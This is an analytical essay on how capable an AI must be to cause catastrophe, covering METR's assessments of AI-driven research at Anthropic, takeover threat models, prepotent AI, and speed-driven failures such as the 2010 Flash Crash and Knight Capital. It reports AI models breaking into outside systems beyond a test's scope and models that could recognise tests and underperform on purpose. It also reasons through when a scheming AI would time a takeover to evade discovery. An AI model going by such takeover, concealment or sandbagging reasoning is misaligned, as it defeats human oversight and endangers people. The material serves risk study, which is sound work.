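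Whether the collection counts as uniform depends partly on how long it has to respond. At any moment it will lack any service that nobody has yet asked for. If it can quickly add each missing service on request, the collection as a whole has no lasting weak spots, even though every member remains narrow. The members must also have different weaknesses. The attack on KataGo also worked on other Go programs, so a committee of Go programs might have lost to it.

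This is why a crowd of specialists differs from a crowd of copies. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* considers a case in which the number of copies of a human-level AI starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million, and the report argues that together they would amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy became more capable. That may be right if the original has no serious gaps, but every copy would share any gap it did have, such as being unable to load a washing machine.

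### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for self-repair depends on AI being good at AI research, and the best evidence on that comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

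The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

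This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI development at one company, but much weaker evidence that AI is repairing its own weak spots. The index gives each model a single score, which can rise quickly even if the model's worst abilities don't improve. If progress is now twice as fast on well-specified tasks but no faster on the rest, the acceleration is making the models more uneven. Evidence of repair would be a set of scores for separate abilities in which the lowest scores rose fastest, and this may be getting harder to produce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

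An AI's weak spots could slow the research needed to fix them. If half of a researcher's time goes on programming and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant programming would at most double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a model of this kind to analyse Anthropic's reports of increased output, although some of his colleagues disagree with him. If choosing what to investigate is the slow part, an AI with poor research judgement will take longer to improve that judgement. But METR saw neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

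Google DeepMind's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. In October, the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and noted that people were still involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

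The two statements may both be true. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process if it replaces work people would otherwise have done, or if each new advance is harder than the last. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks in that time, but frequent releases don't show that abilities are growing faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it is directly about the speed of research, and an executive promoting new products has reasons to make them sound impressive.

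### Errors at the edge of ability

Even a system far above humans at everything would make mistakes, because every learner has tasks that are only just within its reach. Training depends on such tasks, because reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's better attempts with its worse ones. If the model succeeds every time, there is no difference to learn from, and developers have to find harder tasks.

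The same thing happens when people use the system. On the S-shaped curve used for Epoch's index, with the slope set to 1, a model whose capability is 3 units above a task's difficulty succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. If its capability rises by 10 units, it will almost never fail at the old tasks. But if its users then give it tasks that are 10 units harder, it will fail about 5 per cent of the time, as before.

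An AI can make these mistakes without being worse than humans at the task, since humans might fail at it every time. The mistakes may also be harder for people to catch than a bad chess puzzle. When one superhuman chess program beats another, the loser has made a mistake somewhere, but a human spectator may need a third program to find it.

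## How capable must an AI be to cause a catastrophe?

An AI with serious weaknesses can still kill people, and how capable it must be depends on whether the harm is a large accident, a global catastrophe or human extinction. A large accident kills hundreds or thousands of people, or costs billions, while the rest of the world carries on. A global catastrophe seriously damages humanity as a whole, and a common rough threshold is ten million deaths.

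Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, which is far short of extinction. Something that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would still leave about eight million survivors, and to kill everyone it would have to reach submarine crews, Antarctic research stations and remote islands. A program could cause a large accident by misreading a sensor and shutting down a power grid in winter, but nobody has described a way of killing everyone that is nearly as simple.

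### What goes into a threshold

A capability threshold can be a level of a single ability, and AI companies set such thresholds in their safety policies. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Most catastrophes would take several abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge to work together. Suppose a plan has five steps, each needing a different ability, and a system succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time. The whole plan would work about 33 per cent of the time. If the success rate at just one step fell to 10 per cent, the plan would work only about 4 per cent of the time, and even perfect performance on the other four steps would raise that only to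 10 per cent.

Access can make up for missing abilities. An AI that already runs a power grid doesn't need to know how to hack into one. Access can also make a harmless ability harmful, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In four security tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real outside organisations. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The same hacking would have been harmless in a sealed test. Access rarely led to such incidents, though. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

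The threshold also depends on how vulnerable the world is. If someone discovered a cheap way to make a deadly pathogen in a kitchen, an AI would need much less skill to help start a pandemic. The threshold would fall for every system at once, so even a model released years earlier could become able to cause a catastrophe without being changed.

### The first system that is able to do it

There is an argument that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will be only just capable enough. Suppose that causing the catastrophe requires a capability score of 100, and that each new AI scores 2 points higher than the last. The first AI to reach the threshold will then score less than 102. A superintelligence that scores 1,000 would come much later, and if an earlier AI had already caused human extinction, nobody would be left to build it.

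The argument relies on an analogy with humans, who may be nearly the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilisation. Greater intelligence is harder for evolution to produce, and the first species intelligent enough to build such a civilisation does so, even if it is only just intelligent enough. That species is therefore unlikely to be far more intelligent than it needed to be.

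But the analogy depends on speed. People went from the first farms to computers in about ten thousand years, which gave evolution little time to make them more intelligent. AI developers produce better models every few months. If an AI needed ten years to cause a catastrophe, much more capable systems would arrive long before it finished. The first AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe therefore matters most when the harm would happen quickly compared with the rate at which AI improves.

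One objection is that AI development moves in large jumps. Before OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, nobody trained a model 90 per cent as large, because such a small difference would not have been worth the expense. If each generation is ten times as capable as the last, the first system able to cause a catastrophe could be almost ten times as capable as it needs to be.

This objection was stronger a few years ago. Companies now release new versions of their models so often that each step is presumably smaller. But a single ability can still improve very suddenly, as happened when software that preserved a model's reasoning helped the model master ARC-AGI-3. A company could cross a dangerous threshold in the same way, by giving an existing model a better memory.

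The argument also wrongly treats capability as one number. The table shows an invented AI that improves over three years and a harm that requires three abilities, with scores in human standard deviations.

| Ability | Level the harm requires | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Biology | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The system can first cause the harm in year 3, when its persuasion reaches the required level. By then, its programming is 5 units better than it needs to be. So the first system that can cause a catastrophe may be only just able to do so and still be vastly better than its opponents at something they need to defend against.

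### Would it improve first, or wait?

Self-improvement could also carry a system far past the capability needed to cause a catastrophe. Making an AI somewhat better takes the skill of a good AI researcher, and wiping out humanity presumably takes much more. If so, an AI would be able to improve itself before it could kill everyone. A nuclear reactor is similar. It gives off little radiation below the critical point, but just above that point the reaction grows so quickly that the first lethal dose may be many times larger than needed to kill.

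Whether this happens depends on how fast the AI's capability grows and how long the catastrophe takes. If capability grows by 1 per cent a day and the catastrophe takes a month, the AI will be about 35 per cent more capable at the end than at the start. If the catastrophe takes a year, the AI will be about 38 times as capable. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala found no good reason to set a minimum on how long AI would take to reach a superhuman level, and considered it plausible that AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The acceleration at Anthropic is much slower than that. A system might also improve itself for a while and then stall above the threshold for a catastrophe but far below superintelligence.

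A patient system would wait before doing anything harmful. If Bostrom's paperclip machine had a 99 per cent chance of taking over the world today, and another week of improvement would raise its chances to 99.9999 per cent, then by waiting it would gain almost a full percentage point and lose only a week's worth of paperclips. If every dangerous system reasoned like this, the first one able to take over would not be the first one to try.

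But waiting also has risks. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week that people discover the machine's plans, or that a rival AI with different goals gets ahead of it. Waiting a week then lowers the machine's chance of success to about 98 per cent, so it should act today. A much weaker system might have a stronger reason to hurry. If it expects a better AI to replace it next month, a 10 per cent chance of taking over now may be the best it will get. It would probably fail, and people would learn that AI systems try such things. This reasoning about when to act applies only to systems that plan a catastrophe, not to a program that causes one by mistake.

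The strongest objection is that it is hard to name a way for a weak system to cause extinction. Most proposals have the AI invent something extraordinary, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves, but an AI able to do that could probably also improve itself. Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics could kill enormous numbers of people, but it is hard to see how a weak system would use them to kill everybody.

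But an AI of average human ability could do far more than one person of that ability, because a company could run a million copies of it, day and night, and teach each new skill only once. The copies could take over a large share of the world's work, which would give them access to things no hacker could reach. Even that would fall short of extinction, since many people could get by without the economy and governments would have time to respond. The argument from the first sufficient system is therefore convincing for large accidents and plausible for global catastrophes, but nobody has yet explained how such a system could cause extinction.

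### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set a threshold for losing control of the world without mentioning intelligence. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

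Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities that might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI might outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, or manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources. It might also copy itself and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. A virus can kill an animal this way without being more intelligent than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system. Critch and Krueger call such sets of abilities "minimum viable existential risks", and recommend studying them instead of superintelligence.

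Of these three examples, only copying clearly supports the idea that a limited AI would be enough, because it doesn't require outstanding intelligence. An AI that outdoes all the world's scientists and engineers together is already close to superintelligence, at least in research. The case for manipulation is also weaker than it looks. Critch and Krueger use the example of the Holocaust, which one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about. But Hitler also had a state, an army and a great many willing helpers, so the example shows how much harm persuasion can do in a vulnerable society.

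CHAI, the research centre where Critch worked, described prepotence in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020) as weaker than superintelligence and more likely to come first. "Weaker" here means that prepotence requires fewer abilities, not less power. A prepotent technology is unstoppable by definition, while a superintelligence on a computer with no connection to the outside world might be stoppable.

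A prepotent AI could also cause human extinction without planning to. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work on the seabed and on Mars. An unstoppable technology that kept transforming the Earth could eventually remove one of these conditions as a side effect. Critch and Krueger consider any particular route unlikely, but think there are so many that the total risk is high. For example, if there were 50 independent ways for the change to make the Earth uninhabitable, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 64 per cent. This makes extinction easier to imagine once a technology is unstoppable, but doesn't explain how a weak system would become unstoppable.

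In a later book chapter, Sotala distinguished the ability to take over the world from the lesser ability to cause a global catastrophe, and argued that an AI could acquire the lesser ability anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified AI catastrophes by the AI's level of development, and argued that different kinds dominate at different levels. Some could happen before an AI begins to improve itself, others while it is escaping from human control, and others after it has taken over. If they are right, progress in AI replaces some dangers with others, and protection against the early ones may be useless against the later ones.

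### Can people stop a weak system?

The general reply to worries about limited AI is that people can stop a weak system because it doesn't foresee that they will try to switch it off, and so does nothing to prevent them. When it starts doing damage, people notice, turn it off and repair what they can. A superintelligence would foresee this and might behave perfectly until nobody could stop it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives reasons to extend this reply to AI that is somewhat more intelligent than people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the oceans, because they live in a society that has accumulated knowledge and tools and lets them use both. An AI can read much of that knowledge on the internet, but it can't own a company, hold office or operate a factory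 unless people let it.

Grace also argues that one clever system shouldn't be able to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace acknowledges that this argument doesn't apply to an AI that is itself the size of a society. That exception is more relevant now than it was in 2022, since OpenAI has already used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

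Some of her evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. She observes that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always leads to power. It is also a reason to doubt that people can always get rid of something stupid. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and have been trying to wipe out the dangerous ones for over a century.

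People can stop a weak system only if they notice the problem in time, can switch the system off, and are willing to do so. The damage also has to be reversible. Any of these conditions can fail even if the system isn't clever. In the 2010 market crash, trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes, before most people understood what was happening. Unplugging one computer won't stop a program that has copied itself to others. A hospital or an army that depends on an AI may keep using it after it has begun to fail, because stopping seems worse.

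Critch and Krueger allow for this last possibility. Under their definition, a technology is prepotent only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. Because people rarely all agree, Critch and Krueger also describe a category of AI that would lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. Such an AI could cause extinction without being able to resist correction, if it were useful enough that people kept putting the correction off.

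### The effect of uneven abilities

Morris and colleagues argue that jaggedness raises some risks and lowers others. A model that is superhuman at programming or science but poor at understanding its situation may pursue a narrow objective with great skill and fail to anticipate the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish legend. But a model with large gaps in its abilities can't carry out a complicated plan across many fields by itself. It depends on people to fill the gaps, so there is arguably less risk that it will escape their control.

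So the same weakness can be dangerous or reassuring. A model that is brilliant at chemistry but can't tell a factory from a simulation of one is more likely than a sensible model to cause an explosion by accident, and less likely to take over the factory on purpose. But the weakness is no longer reassuring if a malicious person supplies the abilities the model lacks. A terrorist who already has a laboratory and a plan, for example, may only need an AI that is good at chemistry.

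Company safety policies mostly focus on high scores in particular dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues recommend also tracking the floor, the general level a model reaches across many tasks. They think a rising floor makes dangerous new strengths more likely and may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. This fits the arithmetic of the five-step plan, where raising the lowest success rate from 10 to 80 per cent made the plan eight times as likely to work. But they have no data yet on how their jaggedness scores relate to actual harm, and they call for research on it.

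Sceptics of AI takeover rely heavily on these gaps. They argue that developers remove only the flaws that interfere with a system's work. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. Similarly, a future AI may be superb at its job and hold an equally strange belief that would matter only when it tried something new, such as taking over the world. It could not count on correcting itself, because it would have to do so with the same flawed mind. For example, a machine that was certain the Earth was flat would find ever more elaborate ways to explain away evidence that it was round.

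A takeover would also raise questions that reasoning alone could not settle, such as whether a new material behaves as predicted. The AI would have to experiment, and people might notice. If it needed ten experiments, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of discovery would be about 65 per cent. Each failed attempt would lead to better monitoring, tighter laws and more safety research, making a takeover harder for the next AI. The AI might also have to defeat many other equally capable AI systems.

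The weakest part of this case is the idea that world conquest would be unlike anything the AI had learned to do. Companies want AI that can plan strategy, persuade people, find security holes, invent technology and run large organisations. An AI trained to manage a multinational corporation would have practised most of the skills a takeover requires. The limits on prediction may not support the case much either. Sotala agrees that nobody can predict complicated events far ahead, but sees no reason to think humans are close to the limit. In a forecasting contest, the best amateurs made more accurate predictions than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away.

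The sceptics are right that flawed systems would usually fail to conquer the world. Whether this keeps people safe depends on how often systems try and how much people learn from the failures. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt is reassuring if there are three attempts and people respond to each. If there are a thousand attempts and defences don't improve, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

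### Safe because they are limited

Reviewers of real models already treat missing abilities as a reason for reassurance. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

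Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose and so appear less capable than it is.

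If a model is safe only because it lacks certain abilities, that safety ends when it acquires them. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the newer model could fully automate AI research.

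In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous. But the threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and that is becoming difficult. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough.

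## Can speed alone make an AI dangerous?

People can stop a weak system if they notice in time what it is doing, but a fast one may finish before they notice. To be dangerous, it doesn't need to be as capable as Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would ever have a human insight, however fast it ran, but a mind that limited could still harm many people if it acted fast enough.

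### Damage and response time

The damage a system does is roughly its rate of harm multiplied by the time people take to notice the problem, find its cause and stop it. If a faulty program loses $1,000 a second, its owners lose $60,000 if they take a minute to stop it and half that if they take 30 seconds.

Automated systems that react to one another can also increase the rate of loss. The table compares a steady loss of $1,000 a second with a loss that starts at $1,000 a second and doubles its rate every ten seconds.

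| Response time | Loss at a steady rate | Loss if the rate doubles every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $30,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 minute | $60,000 | $909,000 |
| 2 minutes | $120,000 | $59 million |

In the last column, taking two minutes instead of one makes the loss 65 times as large. Real processes eventually stop doubling because the money or the targets run out, but the loss can be large by then.

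Two booksellers on Amazon provided a harmless example in 2011. One seller's program priced a textbook about flies at 1.27 times the other seller's price, and the other's program charged very slightly less than the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the more expensive copy passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. The prices changed only about once a day, so they got that high only because the sellers weren't checking them. Either rule would have been fairly sensible alone. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues make the general point in *A new sociology of humans and machines* that nobody can deduce what a network of people and machines will do from the behaviour of either alone.

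The writer Piero Scaruffi doubts that the singularity is near and worries instead about the speed of machines. Scaruffi (2018), in *The Dangers of Machine Intelligence*, points out that people understand the algorithms they write. But when thousands of machines run them at enormous speed and react to one another, nobody can check the results in time, so people have to accept them. He suspects that the solution will be speed limits for algorithms, with an exception only for "cops", programs that stop other programs from causing trouble.

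A police program could also be wrong, and nobody would be quick enough to check it. But it could be much simpler than the programs it polices, because it wouldn't need to be able to do their work to detect a problem. Enforcing the speed limit would be harder, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that September. By 2.30 p.m., bad economic news from Europe had pushed the Dow Jones, an index of American share prices, down by about 2.5 per cent. At 2.32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The E-mini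 is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The firm sold through a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, set its orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold led to five trades, the program would eventually sell about 1.8 times as fast as it would have without this feedback. With twelve trades per contract, the selling would keep accelerating until something else stopped it.

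The official report describes high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other traders, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to ordinary shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some of the firms then stayed out of the market.

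With so few buyers left, some shares in large companies sold for a cent, while others sold for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. ForexLive (2010) reports that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, so some traders were looking at old prices.

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading at sensible prices again, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

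The selling program followed a rule that fits into one sentence, and a person had chosen to let it ignore the price, though popular accounts sometimes blame the crash on AI. High-frequency programs made the fall faster and probably deeper, but investors were already frightened. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the official report, says there was "no one culprit".

Researchers still dispute how much each participant contributed to the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that the algorithms' interactions made it difficult to isolate the role of any single trader or firm.

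### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost a large sum in 2012 because of one server, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, a technician copied new trading code to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and stopped once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new trading code also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

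On 1 August, 212 ordinary customer orders reached the eighth server, and it sent small orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If it had shut the system down after two minutes, it would have lost about $20 million and saved the other $440 million. This is a rough estimate, because the loss came from all the unwanted positions Knight had built up and probably didn't grow evenly. Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

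The main problem at Knight was missing safeguards, rather than slow human reactions. From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, gave no automatic warning and couldn't stop the orders. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have reached its limit in about a second, so an automatic stop connected to the limit would have kept the incident too small for most people to hear about.

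### Price swings too quick for people

Some market events end before a person could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such events. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. *Scientific Reports* published a later version of the paper in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

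They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day. The two they illustrate each lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it.

The sizes of crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary price movements. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They interpret these thresholds as the boundary between a market where people and machines both trade and one where only machines do.

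Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from and many of them do the same thing at once. In their model, traders look at the last m price movements, which gives 2^(m+1) strategies. If 1,000 traders look at the last 3 movements, they share 16 strategies, or about 60 traders per strategy, and the typical price swing is at least 144 units. If they look at the last 12, they have 8,192 strategies and rarely crowd together, so the typical swing is about 30 units.

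Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, dispute the explanation that these crashes come from programs reacting to one another. They examined 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008, and in about 60 per cent of them a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. A person could have placed that order, so most of the crashes didn't require programs to interact. Shares with few waiting orders were more vulnerable. Goldman Sachs had 124 crashes in 2008, while Apple, whose shares were much easier to trade, had nine. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, also found that the supply of willing buyers and sellers was the main factor.

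Braun and colleagues couldn't settle the matter because their timestamps were accurate only to the second. But both sides agree that these swings happen and that nobody can interrupt one. The swings do little damage by themselves. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, each directly affects only a single stock, and they happen so often that many traders have stopped tracking them. Johnson and colleagues suggest a link to the financial crisis because the ten most affected stocks all belonged to financial institutions. That claim is much weaker, since a crisis also makes stocks harder to trade.

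### Flash war

Gizmodo reported Johnson's worry that machines could also act faster than people in cyber-warfare. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, discusses a military version of the Flash Crash, which he calls a "flash war", in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

Suppose two hostile countries have automated ships and drones patrolling the same stretch of sea. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. The other side's defences automatically fire back, and nearby systems on both sides join in. By the time the commanders understand what has happened, they are in a battle that neither of them ordered.

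Escalation between automated military systems would be harder to stop than a market crash because, as Scharre observes, no outside authority in a war can make both sides pause. Armies also keep their systems' rules secret, so neither side can test in advance how its machines will interact with the enemy's. A commander may fear that slowing the machines down for human approval would mean losing to an enemy who doesn't.

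No known war has started like this, so the evidence comes from simulations. In a war game that the research organisation RAND reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries, and all five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. But the models took turns, so the experiment tested judgement more than speed. We can use war games to find ways that things could go wrong, but not to estimate how likely they are.

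An accidental battle also doesn't have to become a war. Leaders have often chosen not to escalate after a deadly incident, and they could do so again as long as people still control the larger weapons. A flash war could become a global catastrophe only if the automatic responses include those weapons.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software attacks usually take longer than trades, but defending against them also takes longer. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026, the security firm Calif worked out how to exploit them with help from AI. Two of the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

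The PHP Foundation released patches for the PHP2Shell flaws on 21 October. Many defenders feared that attackers with AI would break into sites before the owners could install the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the patches appeared. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts within a day or so (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). But German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded, and Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

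By late October there were confirmed break-ins but no reports of mass exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). In the most serious case, a suspected Chinese attacker, assisted by AI, reportedly combined the PHP flaws with another bug to take full control of 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*).

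Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, writes that a search found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, and that the attacker narrowed these to 240 and broke into 24. Acting within a few days was fast enough. Most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches came out, and American federal agencies had until 29 October to install them.

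The attacker had tailored the method to one type of firewall, and dozens of experts have said that most attacks using these flaws would need similar tailoring. This is probably one reason mass break-ins didn't follow. If AI makes tailoring easy, the next pair of flaws could be much worse. But defenders also reacted unusually fast, and some Japanese banks even went offline. It is hard to tell how many break-ins this response prevented.

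After the first repairs, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a further flaw on 23 November that reopened the same line of attack. In early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. So far the episode looks more like an emergency that was handled successfully than a catastrophe, and it only partly supports the fear of fast attackers.

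### Halts, delays and the power to undo

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for trading halts. It was too short for anyone to investigate, but it interrupted the selling loop and let buyers return. The separate pauses at individual firms had the opposite effect because each one removed a possible buyer while the selling continued, so a halt works best when it stops everyone at once.

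American regulators later limited how far a share's price could move in a short time. Braun and colleagues say such measures have had limited success, and point to another large flash crash in American shares in February 2018. Halts can also cause panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. Traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early twice in four days, and the regulators suspended the rule.

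Enforced delays are closer to Scaruffi's speed limits. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which stops the fastest traders from exploiting prices that are slightly out of date. This makes trading between machines fairer, but it doesn't give people time to intervene, because a person needs about a second to react, nearly 3,000 times as long as the delay. A delay long enough for people would take away speed that traders value highly. Johnson and colleagues mention that a company was building a new transatlantic cable just to save 5 milliseconds.

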